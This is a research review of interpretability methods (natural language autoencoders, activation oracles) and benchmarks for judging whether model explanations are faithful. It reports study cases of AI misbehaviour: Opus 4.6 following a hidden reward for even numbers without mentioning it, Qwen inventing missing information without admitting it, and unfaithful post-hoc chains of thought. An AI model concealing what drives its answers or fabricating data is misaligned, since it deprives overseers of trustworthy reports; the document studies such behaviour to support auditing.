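In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld argue that reconstruction is the wrong kind of test for explanations decoded from activations. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to identify the activation from the list of words alone. In that case, an experimenter could replace the part about bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class without changing the reconstruction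 score. If the score did change, it would be because the new words changed the reconstructed vector, whether or not they were true.

In an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5, researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model activated an internal feature that seemed to represent Texas, then answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and substituted one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This tested the explanation, because the swap should not have produced California's capital if the feature had not represented the state in question.

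Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that reconstruction is related to truth. Deleting a single true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the text also did more damage than deleting an unrelated false claim. Šekrst and Geld argue that this is expected if the score measures closeness to the text, since true claims are usually the closest. All the deleted claims concerned the input, so the experiment doesn't show whether true claims about what an activation does also improve reconstruction more than false ones.

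### Changing one claim at a time

Deleting a claim shows whether the reconstruction needs it, but not whether a false version would do just as well. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this on an autoencoder for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. He changed specific claims to false alternatives, one at a time, and measured the drop in reconstruction quality:

drop = r(z) − r(z with one claim changed)

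On this scale, r is 0 for reconstructions paired with the wrong activations and 1 for perfect ones. The original descriptions scored 0.84. Changing a claim lowered the score by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of the 1,517 claims. The share was 1.6% at a threshold of 0.10 and 4.2% at 0.02.

The reconstruction score gave almost no evidence for or against 98% of the claims. The audit also misses some real dependence. In a related control, reconstruction picked out a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the audit missed dependence at the same rate, the corrected share of claims that reconstruction depended on would still be only about 8%. Many details may not have been in the activation, since a simple classifier also recovered specific facts much less accurately than the general topic.

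Dingeto found a different problem in small models trained on template stories, where he knew exactly what each activation should contain. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed what he calls private codes, false wording that the reconstruction depended on. For example, if a verbalizer always wrote "red" for blue objects, its reconstructor could learn to rebuild "blue" from "red", and the pair would score well while misleading human readers.

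Replacing the reconstructor with an independently trained one exposed the codes. In the parts of the stories where codes had formed, the share of claims that affected reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect. Translating a description into French might not expose such a code, because the translation would still name the wrong colour. The checks on the Claude autoencoders therefore don't rule out such codes, although Dingeto's evidence for them comes only from toy models.

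His remedy is to train the target model so that a simple classifier can read chosen facts from its activations. New verbalizers then stated those facts almost perfectly in the toy setting. On Pythia-160M, a small real language model, 44% of their words were true, compared with 6% without the extra training. The method covers only facts chosen in advance, and it requires changing the model being explained.

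### Does better reconstruction bring more confabulation?

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained autoencoders for three open models and found that descriptions became less reliable as reconstruction improved. They used a language model as a judge in three separate roles: answering questions using only the description, comparing the description's claims with the source text, and counting faults in the writing.

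An index combining unsupported claims and writing faults rose with the FVE (correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90). Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so these figures don't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation. But they do count against the hope that more training will remove confabulation.

In the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, the source text contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims in the descriptions. Yet the judge could use the same descriptions to pick the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 96% of the time. One example shows how both can happen. A passage said that Jonn Hart was a stage name and gave the singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly indicated that the passage was revealing a name, but offered Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell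 instead.

These rates may slightly exaggerate the problem, because the judge saw only the text before the activation. A correct statement about what the model was planning to write could count as unsupported.

Lek and colleagues also identify a blind spot in the training objective. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the description says "horizontal". This rules out half of the possibilities. But the reconstructor has to make a single guess, and left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do. For activations and guesses of length 1, the lowest achievable error is

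2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. In both cases μ is zero and the error is 2, so "horizontal" earns no reward.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise using the description. If the noisy copy lies between "up" and "right", the word "horizontal" identifies the original as "right" and is rewarded. The table compares the two methods.

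| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, standard | Classification accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA reduced confabulation without making the descriptions much less useful for classifying texts. For two of the three models, though, its descriptions were somewhat worse for predicting whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification. Most claims still lacked support, and the new reward doesn't check claims against the text either.

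### Questions an auditor would ask

An auditor cares more about finding out why a model did something than about whether the source text supports an explanation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests around that kind of question in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, using Qwen3-8B as the target model.

In one test, the model read 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside each correct answer, then one with the square beside a wrong answer. When it got the last question wrong, the researchers asked it again without the square. The square had influenced the model if it now answered correctly, but not if it made the same mistake. The researchers collected 438 cases of each kind and asked a judge to tell them apart using the description decoded at the last square.

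This is a better test of faithfulness than a similar one by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, where the question was whether the squares marked right or wrong answers, because anyone can see that from the prompt. Whether the square changed the answer is a fact about the model, and the researchers had established it by changing the input.

Performance on this test improved only during the first 100 training steps. None of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the autoencoder helped much, even though giving it activations from several layers and positions improved other scores. This may be because the activation contains little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Bazzani and Mossing cite a later study by Karvonen and others, in which natural language autoencoders were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

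Another test used 62 clerical tasks that Qwen could not complete because information was missing. The researchers kept the runs in which it invented the information without admitting it, and checked whether the descriptions contained phrases such as "mock license records". The check falsely flagged about 1% of honest transcripts. But the results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use them to compare autoencoders.

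Longer training made some descriptions worse for auditing. Mentions of a plausible technique for solving a maths problem became less common after the early training steps, while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful for reconstructing the activation had displaced details useful to an auditor.

The researchers also tried rewarding claims that a judge could confirm. Doing this throughout training made the descriptions vague, with phrases such as "academic event or presentation announcement". Using this reward for only the last fifty steps made claims about the text much more accurate and the descriptions only slightly vaguer. However, the descriptions became less likely to mention concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations.

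### Could a reader do as well without the activations?

A correct decoded answer is evidence about a model's internals only if the reader could not have worked it out in another way. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, call information privileged if one can get it by inspecting the model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Their control gives the input text to a language model that has no access to the activations and asks it the same questions.

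They tested two older kinds of reader. Patchscopes inserts an activation into another prompt without special training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations, as activation oracles do. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency, and the table shows average accuracy.

| Model | Patchscopes | LIT | Input text only |
|---|---|---|---|
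| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 64% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 27% | 61% | 68% |

The activations gave the readers no overall advantage. In a further experiment, Li and colleagues trained a program to recover the input text from the activations, then had a model answer from the recovered text. This two-step method did about as well as LIT on most of the tasks. A reader might therefore be reconstructing the input and answering from its own general knowledge.

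To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers trained the target model on facts about imaginary people. LIT identified the person's country 72% of the time when the facts followed stereotypes associated with the names, but 3% of the time when the researchers shuffled the facts. When both the names and the facts were invented, neither method answered any question correctly, although the target model had learned the facts.

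They also reversed the arrangement, teaching the invented facts to the reader instead of the target. The readers got 12% to 50% of the answers right, depending on the question and the method. A reader that reported only what the target knew should have scored zero, so these correct answers came from the readers' own knowledge.

More recent readers do better. Karvonen and colleagues ran a version of the shuffled-facts experiment using activations from prompts that contained only a person's name. Their oracles answered about 14% of open-ended questions correctly for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained reader answered about 5% correctly on the open models. In the secret-word game, the word also appears nowhere in the input, so that game is a good test too.

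Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group, historical period or native language from either the writer's text or decoded descriptions of the activations that text had produced. For almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen did better with the descriptions. This is evidence that the activations held information that Qwen couldn't report when asked. But the verbalizer that wrote the descriptions had been specially trained to summarize text, which might have made it better at spotting clues about the writer. Training another copy of Qwen in the same way, but on the text itself, would test this.

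A decoded explanation can fail the control and still be true. If a description lists a patient's age as 70 and the profile gives the same age, the description is correct, but it gives a doctor no reason to think that the age influenced the diagnosis.

### What the decoded state did

Even privileged information may have no effect on the answer. Dingeto trained a model so that chosen facts were easy to read from its activations, but patching those activations changed the model's behaviour by only about 0.003. Asvin G. and Lindsey likewise found a readable signal of uncertainty that had almost no influence on the model's next prediction.

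To find out whether a decoded state matters, researchers have to change it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this by editing descriptions. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Opus 4.6 completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit", and the description decoded at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese", then rebuilt an activation from each version. They added the difference, Δ, to the model's own activation:

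h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

α sets the strength of the change. When it was high enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the model often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the change succeeded only about half the time. Some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the one rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6.

The edit might have worked merely by making the word "mouse" more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, while the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the decoded descriptions increased the share of odd numbers more than adding a random vector did.

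Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the added vector works like a new instruction that even numbers are penalized. The experiment shows that the model's choice responds to this information, but it doesn't show whether the original state was a belief, a copy of the instructions or a leaning towards even numbers. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

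Claims about whether a model thinks it is being tested have the same weakness. According to Anthropic, descriptions pointed to such awareness on 26% of problems in a coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The measure also rose and fell when researchers pushed the activations towards or away from awareness. But a state that tracked how artificial a prompt looks might produce the same results. Even if the measure detects awareness, showing that the awareness changed the model's behaviour would take further evidence.

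Šekrst and Geld suggest making such tests routine. An auditor would edit a description's claim about what a state does, then rebuild the activation from the edited description. If the rebuilt activation stayed the same, the reconstruction score would not support that claim. Otherwise, the auditor would add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and check whether the behaviour changed as expected from the claim. Adding a random vector of the same length instead would show how much of the change came from disturbing the model at all.

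Being decodable is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for an explanation to be faithful. A reader can invent details or report information that the model never used. A claim about a step inside the model does need something there that corresponds to it, but a reader may fail to find it. One of Torrielli and colleagues' oracles named the secret word 6% of the time using activations from halfway through the target model and 41% of the time using those from three-quarters of the way through. A claim about which inputs matter, such as a patient's age, may need no decoding, because researchers can test it by changing the input.

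## Testing the tests with synthetic explanations

Faithfulness measures often produce different results for the same explanation, and comparing the measures with one another can't show which result is right. Even when two measures produce the same result, they may share a fault. To test a measure, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know.

Chan and colleagues could use random scores as feature attributions known to be bad, but random text doesn't work as a bad natural-language explanation. Zaman and Srivastava instead use knowledge editing to give the model a reason, then write one explanation that matches the reason and one that doesn't.

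### One answer, two reasons

They call their framework Causal Diagnosticity. One of its questions is "Is Rihanna a singer?" The researchers edit one copy of a model so that it treats Rihanna as a researcher, and another so that it treats her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "No", but for different reasons. The test then has three steps:

1. Write an explanation for each copy: "No, Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" and "No, Rihanna is a lawyer, not singer."
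2. Have the faithfulness measure score both explanations as accounts of the first copy's answer.
3. Check whether the explanation that mentions the researcher gets the higher score.

Both explanations support the same answer, so a measure can't succeed just by checking that the explanation and the answer agree. Both are also false of the real Rihanna, and they have the same form and almost the same length. The main difference is that only one matches what the first copy treats as true.

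In the main experiments, the edit is a sentence in the prompt. The model reads a request to acknowledge some new facts, then the statement that Rihanna is a researcher, then the question. The weights stay the same, but the new prompt makes it a different model M.

Diagnosticity is how often the measure prefers the faithful explanation. Let e⁺ be the faithful explanation in a pair, e⁻ the unfaithful one, and N the number of pairs. For a measure F:

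diagnosticity = (1/N) Σ d

where, for each pair,

- d = 1 if F(x, y, e⁺, M) > F(x, y, e⁻, M)
- d = ½ if the two scores are equal
- d = 0 if F(x, y, e⁺, M) < F(x, y, e⁻, M)

A measure that always scores the faithful explanation higher than the unfaithful one gets 1, and one that scores at random gets about 0.5. A result well below 0.5 means the measure usually scores the unfaithful explanation higher, or the edits didn't work and the labels are wrong.

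### How much depends on ties

Giving half a point for a tie greatly changes the scores of measures that return only a pass or a fail, because both explanations in a pair often get the same result. Suppose such a measure rates the faithful explanation higher in 13 of 1,000 pairs, rates the unfaithful one higher in 11, and ties in 976. Its diagnosticity is 13/1,000, or 0.013, if ties score zero, and (13 + 488)/1,000, or 0.501, if they score half a point.

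The lower figure makes the measure look wrong almost every time, when it nearly always gives the explanations equal scores. The higher figure is fairer, but it doesn't distinguish a measure that almost always ties from one that picks at random. The same problem affects better scores. A measure with 100 wins, 900 ties and no losses gets 0.55, and so does one with 550 wins and 450 losses, although the first is reliable whenever it scores the explanations differently and the second is barely better than chance. Reporting the number of ties alongside the score would show the difference.

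The results below come from the version of Zaman and Srivastava's paper published at the EMNLP conference in November 2025. An earlier preprint has different figures and a bleaker conclusion. How ties are scored could account for very low scores among pass-or-fail measures, but it is unlikely to explain every difference between the versions, since measures with finely graded scores seldom tie.

### The four tasks

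The framework uses four kinds of question, which differ in how much reasoning they require.

| Task | Example | How the two edited models differ |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | Rihanna is a researcher in one and a lawyer in the other |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece as Paris is to which country? | Paris is the capital of France in one and only a city there in the other |
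| Object counting | How many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits? | The two fruits are grape and kiwifruit in one, countertop and kiwifruit in the other |
| Multi-hop reasoning | Does Baldwin have more children than Eastwood, who has seven? | Baldwin has three children in one and four in the other |

In the analogy task, the researchers have to score the pair of explanations on the model that treats Lyon as the capital of France. In that model, "Paris is a city in France, as Athens is a city in Greece" is faithful, and an explanation that calls Paris the capital is not. In the other model, Paris is both a city and the capital, so either explanation could be faithful.

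For multi-hop reasoning, which takes several steps, they started from existing yes/no questions, each with a list of the facts needed to answer it. GPT-4o changed one fact in two ways that left the answer the same, adjusted any other facts that depended on it, and wrote the explanations. The researchers checked the results by hand and kept 200 questions. These pairs are the hardest to tell apart, because the two explanations may share every step and differ only in a single number.

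In all four tasks, the unfaithful explanation gives a reason that the edited model should not have. None of the tasks tests whether a measure can detect an omission, such as a chain of thought that leaves out a hint or an explanation of a hiring decision that leaves out the candidate's gender. High diagnosticity therefore wouldn't show that a measure can find such hidden influences.

### What the measures scored

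Zaman and Srivastava tested simulatability, CC-SHAP and the four tests that damage a chain of thought, using a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion. Each cell of the table gives the figure for Qwen first, then the figure for Gemma.

| Measure | Fact-checking | Object counting | Multi-hop reasoning | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 | 0.561 / 0.810 |
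| Early answering | 0.756 / 0.838 | 0.566 / 0.724 | 0.468 / 0.435 | 0.534 / 0.859 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.534 / 0.427 | 0.614 / 0.579 | 0.542 / 0.402 | 0.590 / 0.639 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.556 / 0.525 | 0.425 / 0.385 | 0.448 / 0.525 | 0.535 / 0.430 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.442 / 0.488 | 0.318 / 0.939 |
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.438 / 0.658 | 0.345 / 0.898 |
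| Simulatability, post-hoc | 0.501 / 0.507 | 0.499 / 0.500 | 0.502 / 0.512 | 0.501 / 0.501 |

The filler-token test, which replaces the explanation with dots, did best overall. It was the only measure to score significantly above 0.5 on every task with both models. In a ranking based on pairwise comparisons across tasks and models, filler tokens got 29 points, early answering 18 and adding mistakes 13.

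Several other scores are hard to distinguish from guessing. With 200 questions, guessing would usually score between about 0.43 and 0.57, and most of the multi-hop scores fall in that range. The analogy scores, including CC-SHAP's 0.318 for Qwen and 0.939 for Gemma, need even more caution. Zaman and Srivastava consider them unreliable because the edits often seem to have failed.

Larger models did not give clearer results. The researchers ran the filler-token test on instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. In order of model size, its diagnosticity was 0.663, 0.942 and 0.903 on object counting, and 0.934, 0.358 and 0.218 on analogy. On fact-checking with the 72-billion-parameter model, filler tokens scored 0.538, while paraphrasing, one of the weakest measures in the main experiment, scored 0.758. The filler-token result therefore applies to the two small models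 in the table, and there is little reason to expect the same ranking with a different model.

### Why simulatability hardly ever moved from 0.5

Simulatability scored between 0.499 and 0.512 in all eight cases, which is what a measure gets when it almost always ties. The version in the experiment gives a small language model 1 for predicting the answer correctly and 0 otherwise, then subtracts its score without the explanation from its score with it, so the only possible results are 1, 0 and −1.

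The explanations also give the answer away. "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" and "Rihanna is a lawyer, not singer" both reveal that the answer is "No", so an observer will make the same prediction from either one and the measure cannot distinguish them. This is the leakage problem that Hase and colleagues described, and here it affects both explanations in a pair equally.

The result therefore counts against this simple version of simulatability but provides little evidence about versions that ask about a related input. If the observer had to predict the edited model's answer to "Is Rihanna a researcher?", the two explanations would lead to opposite predictions, and only the faithful explanation would lead to the right one. Mayne and colleagues' normalized gain uses questions of this type, though they chose theirs from existing records, so the table doesn't show that their measure would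 score 0.5.

### Pass or fail against a numerical score

Zaman and Srivastava also compared pass-or-fail versions of the four corruption tests with versions that measure the change in the answer's probability. For Qwen on the fact-checking task, the filler-token test scored 0.500 in the pass-or-fail version and 0.828 in the probability version. The early-answering test scored 0.496 in the pass-or-fail version and 0.756 in the probability version.

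This is probably because removing either explanation usually has the same effect on which answer the model gives. If Qwen still answers "No" whether dots replace the text about the researcher or the text about the lawyer, both explanations count as unfaithful under the pass-or-fail test and the pair is a tie. The numerical version can still distinguish them if the model's confidence fell by different amounts.

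The numerical version did better in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The exceptions were early answering on multi-hop reasoning, where the difference was 0.02, and paraphrasing on three of the four tasks. On object counting, numerical scoring lowered paraphrasing's result from 0.531 to 0.425. A finer scale helps only if the extra detail reflects faithfulness, and a paraphrase can shift a model's confidence for many reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

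### Small choices in how to damage the text

How a test damages an explanation can matter as much as which test is used. The standard filler-token test replaces every character with three dots, which turns a short sentence into a long string unlike the model's normal input. Zaman and Srivastava instead replaced the whole explanation with a single set of three dots.

| Filler-token test | Fact-checking | Object counting | Multi-hop reasoning | Analogy |
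|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three dots for every character | 0.828 / 0.893 | 0.630 / 0.843 | 0.682 / 0.585 | 0.561 / 0.810 |
| Three dots in total | 0.948 / 0.928 | 0.661 / 0.856 | 0.742 / 0.765 | 0.786 / 0.962 |

The shorter replacement did better in every case, with an improvement of 0.18 for Gemma on multi-hop reasoning. Stars, dashes, dollar signs and paragraph marks gave about the same results as dots. The researchers conclude that more natural damage makes the test more robust.

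Early answering has a similar weakness. It kept the first third of the explanation's characters, even if the cut fell in the middle of a word. One explanation stated that the baseball player Satchel Paige plays the sport of hurling. The cut left only "Satchel Paige profess", and the model's probability for "No" fell from 0.96 to 0.05. The test gave this explanation a very high faithfulness score, 0.91, but the broken word may have caused some of the fall. When the researchers cut explanations at more sensible points, such as the end of a clause, the results for the two models became more alike on every task except analogy.

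The other two tests rely on a small language model to alter the text, which it doesn't always do as the test requires. One explanation, about whether P. G. Wodehouse's favourite book was *The Hunger Games*, gave the year he died and the year the book came out. The "paraphrase" added that this could not have been his favourite book and that the best answer was "No". The main model had previously leaned towards "yes", and a change in its answer after the paraphrase would show only the effect of the new argument.

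### What the winning test compares

There is a further reason to be careful about the success of filler tokens. The score is z − z′, the drop in the probability of the original answer when dots replace the explanation. When the replacement is three dots in total, both explanations in a pair turn into exactly the same text. As long as both had led the model to the same answer, z′ is the same for both and cancels out:

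(z⁺ − z′) − (z⁻ − z′) = z⁺ − z⁻

The measure then gives a higher score to whichever explanation makes the model more confident in its answer, and removing the explanation does not affect the comparison. Suppose the model gives "No" a probability of 0.95 with the explanation that Rihanna is a researcher, 0.85 with the explanation that she is a lawyer, and 0.70 with three dots in place of an explanation. The two explanations score 0.25 and 0.15. If the probability with the dots were 0.40, they would score 0.55 and 0.45, and the faithful explanation would still score 0.10 higher. This also explains why the choice of symbol has little effect. Qwen scored 0.948 on fact-checking with each of the five symbols.

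Preferring the explanation that raises the model's confidence makes sense in the Rihanna case. The edited model's prompt states that she is a researcher, so an explanation that calls her a lawyer contradicts the prompt and probably lowers the model's confidence. But confidence can also rise because an explanation is fluent or forceful. The two explanations in each pair were written to be alike in those respects, but explanations that models write in ordinary use are not matched this way. A measure could therefore do well in this framework and still rate a persuasive but unfaithful explanation as faithful outside it.

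The cancellation affects the ranking of two explanations of the same answer by the same model, but not other uses of the score, such as averaging it over many questions to see how much a model relies on its written reasoning. Likewise, a high diagnosticity doesn't validate those other uses.

### Measures the framework can't test

Causal Diagnosticity evaluates a measure by using it to score an explanation that the model did not write. It therefore cannot evaluate the insertion test of Atanasova and colleagues, or any other test that needs a new explanation from the model, because the result would not be a score for the supplied sentence about the researcher.

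The framework also needs a separate score for each explanation. The correlation in *The Probabilities Also Matter* is calculated over a set of explanations, so it can't score a single one. *Walk the Talk?* produces a score for each question, but estimates it partly from the rest of the dataset and relies on how often a concept appears across many explanations.

These exclusions cover some of the most informative tests of self-explanations. To check such a test, researchers need a model whose own explanations are sometimes faithful and sometimes not, and a way to know which are which. If they planted a bias in the model, they would know what a faithful explanation should mention, but they would still have to get the model to mention the bias in some explanations and leave it out of others.

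FUR, the unlearning method of Tutek and colleagues, can score a sentence from any source, but the usual form of editing doesn't test it fairly, because FUR removes information from a model's weights and the edited fact about Rihanna is in the prompt. Editing the weights would be fairer.

### Labels from experts

A more direct way to get known answers is to ask experts which explanations are faithful. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected chains of thought from four models on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Two specialists in language-model reasoning labelled each chain independently. They then discussed the chains they disagreed on or were unsure about, refined their categories, and checked each other's labels. The researchers dropped any chain on which the specialists still disagreed.

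This left more than 1,000 chains, about a third of them labelled unfaithful. The labels fall into two broad groups. In "post-hoc reasoning", the steps seem to justify an answer the model had already reached. In "spurious reasoning chains", the steps look coherent but don't connect properly to the question or the answer. The most common specific fault was skipping a step, at 24% of cases, followed by selective use of the evidence, at 20%.

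The experts' final agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97 depending on the subject. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 is perfect. But discussing the disputed cases and discarding the unresolved ones was bound to raise kappa. Agreement between people using the same agreed criteria also doesn't show that those criteria identify unfaithful explanations.

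The basic problem is that the experts saw only the text. Shen and colleagues accept that the model's internal reasoning is unobservable, so they use visible signs as a substitute and leave it to future work to test whether these signs match what happens inside the model. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about human judgement applies here. Claude's account of carrying the 1 skips no steps and contains no contradictions, so an expert applying these criteria would have no reason to call it unfaithful. Conversely, a chain that leaves out a step may describe the remaining ones accurately.

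The experts also labelled chains unfaithful more often when the model's answer was wrong (204 of 393, or 52%) than when it was right (185 of 790, or 23%). Models may well explain themselves less faithfully on questions that are too hard for them. But a reader who knows that an answer is wrong may also look harder for faults in the reasoning, and the labels alone can't distinguish between these two causes.

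Shen and colleagues used the labels to compare eleven ways of detecting unfaithful chains. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful chains that the method flags. The table shows F1 scores for six of the methods, averaged over all 16 combinations of model and dataset, where 100 is perfect.

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
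| Language model judging the whole chain | 62 |
| Language model judging each step | 55 |
| Adding mistakes | 45 |
| Early answering | 41 |
| Paraphrasing | 40 |
| Random labels | 32 |

Language-model judges came closest to the experts. This would be expected even if the labels were unrelated to the models' internal reasoning, because judges and experts read the same text and look for similar faults. Early answering instead measures how the model behaves when its reasoning chain is cut short, which the experts never saw. If a chain looks sound but the model ignores it, early answering may correctly classify it as unfaithful and still be scored as wrong because the result differs from the expert label.

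Judges did worse on stronger models. On questions about common misconceptions, the judge that read whole chains scored 76 for Qwen2.5-7B and 51 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Shen and colleagues suggest that stronger models write more convincing but misleading chains. F1 also tends to fall when there are fewer unfaithful chains. This may explain part of the drop in mathematics, where random labels scored 41 for Qwen and 14 for Gemini. On the misconception questions, random labels scored 35 for both models, so a shortage of unfaithful chains is less likely to explain that drop.

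FaithCoT-Bench and Causal Diagnosticity both include the early answering and adding mistakes tests. Early answering did better than adding mistakes in five of the eight comparisons in Causal Diagnosticity and in seven of the 16 in FaithCoT-Bench. These results are too close to justify choosing between the tests on the basis of either benchmark.

### Outputs that show the steps, and explanations made worse on purpose

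In some tasks, the output reveals how the model arrived at it. Suppose a model has to find any two numbers in the list 18, 40, 10, 32 that add up to 50. A search that begins with the first number gives 18 and 32, while one that begins with the largest gives 40 and 10. If the model answers "40 and 10" and explains that it began its search with the first number, its explanation doesn't fit the answer.

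A task like this doesn't require an edited model or an expert's opinion, and the model can write its own explanation, so it could help to check some of the measures that Causal Diagnosticity excludes. But the output only narrows down which procedure the model used. For example, a model might answer "40 and 10" because it noticed the round numbers. Researchers would have to design the questions so that every plausible procedure produces a different output, and few of the tasks for which people want explanations, such as diagnosing heart disease, can be designed this way.

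Researchers can also make an explanation worse by hiding information from the program that writes it. For example, if changing a patient's age reverses a model's verdict, they can have one program explain the verdict from the full profile and another explain it from a profile without the age. The second program can only guess the patient's age. A good measure should usually give a higher score to the explanation based on the full profile.

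The program that sees the age should give the more faithful explanation, but it may still attribute the verdict to cholesterol, in which case neither explanation is faithful. The program that doesn't see the age may also write something vaguer or shorter, so a measure could rank the two correctly just by preferring detail. Researchers could check for this by hiding an irrelevant field from a third program. If the measure lowers that explanation's score just as much, it is reacting to missing information in general rather than to the missing cause.

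Chen and colleagues ran a related check on their precision measure, using explanations that argued for an answer the model had rejected. This mismatch makes the explanations easy to identify as unfaithful. The pairs in Causal Diagnosticity are harder to tell apart, because both explanations support the answer the model gave.

### How often measures disagree

When no known answers are available, researchers can still learn from how often two measures conflict. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, August 2026) applied two recent measures to explanations written by four models on six datasets. About half of the explanations were labelled faithful by one measure and unfaithful by the other.

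One measure makes a small edit to the explanation so that it supports a different answer, then gives it to the model with the original question in a new session. If the model switches to the new answer, the explanation counts as faithful. The other measure averages three scores, which reflect whether the model can use the explanation to answer questions drawn from it, whether rewriting the explanation to support another answer changes the model's prediction, and whether the model detects that it lacks information when important words are missing from the input. The second of these scores overlaps with the first measure.

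If every explanation in the set is either faithful or unfaithful, a conflict means one of the two labels is wrong. With conflicts on half of the explanations, the two measures' error rates must add up to at least 50%, so at least one measure mislabels at least a quarter of the explanations. We can conclude this without knowing which labels are correct. Two measures that were each right 90% of the time could conflict on at most 20% of the explanations.

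Much of this may be due to how Dhaini and colleagues turned scores into labels. The averaged measure gives a number between 0 and 1, and they labelled the top quarter of explanations in each dataset faithful and the rest unfaithful. The other measure has no such quota. If it passes 75 out of 100 explanations, including all 25 that the averaged measure labels faithful, the labels still conflict on the other 50. Two unrelated measures would also conflict on about 50 if the second passed half of the explanations.

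The direction of the conflicts differed between datasets but was consistent across models within each dataset. A mismatch between a fixed quota and a pass rate that varies by task could explain this, but the measures may also measure different things. Comparing the average scores of passing and failing explanations would help distinguish these possibilities, because it needs no cut-off.

The explanations were also unusual. Dhaini and colleagues wanted examples to include in prompts, so they chose questions that a model had first got wrong and had it explain the correct answer. These explanations don't account for the model's original answers, and the rate of conflict might be different for explanations that do.

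The choice of measure still affected model accuracy. Dhaini and colleagues put six worked examples with explanations into each prompt, chosen either by a measure or at random. On school mathematics problems, Mistral 7B's accuracy was 5.7 percentage points lower with the explanations that scored highest on the averaged measure than with random ones, and 40.5 points lower with those that the other measure labelled faithful. With Llama 3.3 70B, choosing by either measure raised accuracy by at least 35 points.

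These changes show how useful the explanations were as examples, not whether they were faithful. Under the measure that had lowered Mistral's accuracy by 40.5 points, choosing the explanations labelled unfaithful also lowered it, by 34.6 points. Dhaini and colleagues recommend that researchers avoid treating a single measure as the truth about an explanation and report disagreement between measures as uncertainty in the result.

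## What evidence would show that synthetic explanations are meaningful

A synthetic explanation is a useful test of a faithfulness measure only if the edited model reasons the way the explanation says. If an edited model answers "No" to "Is Rihanna a singer?", the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not singer" is faithful only if the model answered "No" because it treated her as a researcher. The measure must also give the explanation a high score because the model reasoned this way, regardless of how the explanation is worded.

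If an edit fails, the benchmark can penalize a sound measure. For example, if the copy ignores the edit and answers "No" for some other reason, a measure is right to give the researcher's explanation a low score, but the benchmark counts that score as wrong. Sun also points out that existing sets of explanations with known faithfulness are tied to particular tasks and construction methods, so results from one set may not generalize to others.

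### Whether the edited model expects the text

Zaman and Srivastava used perplexity to check their model edits. A model edited to treat Rihanna as a researcher should assign lower perplexity to an explanation that calls her a researcher than to one that calls her a lawyer. They counted how often the faithful explanation in a pair had the lower perplexity. It did in nearly 100% of fact-checking pairs but in fewer than 50% of analogy pairs. They think the analogy edits worked less well because those edits contradict widely known facts, such as which city is a country's capital.

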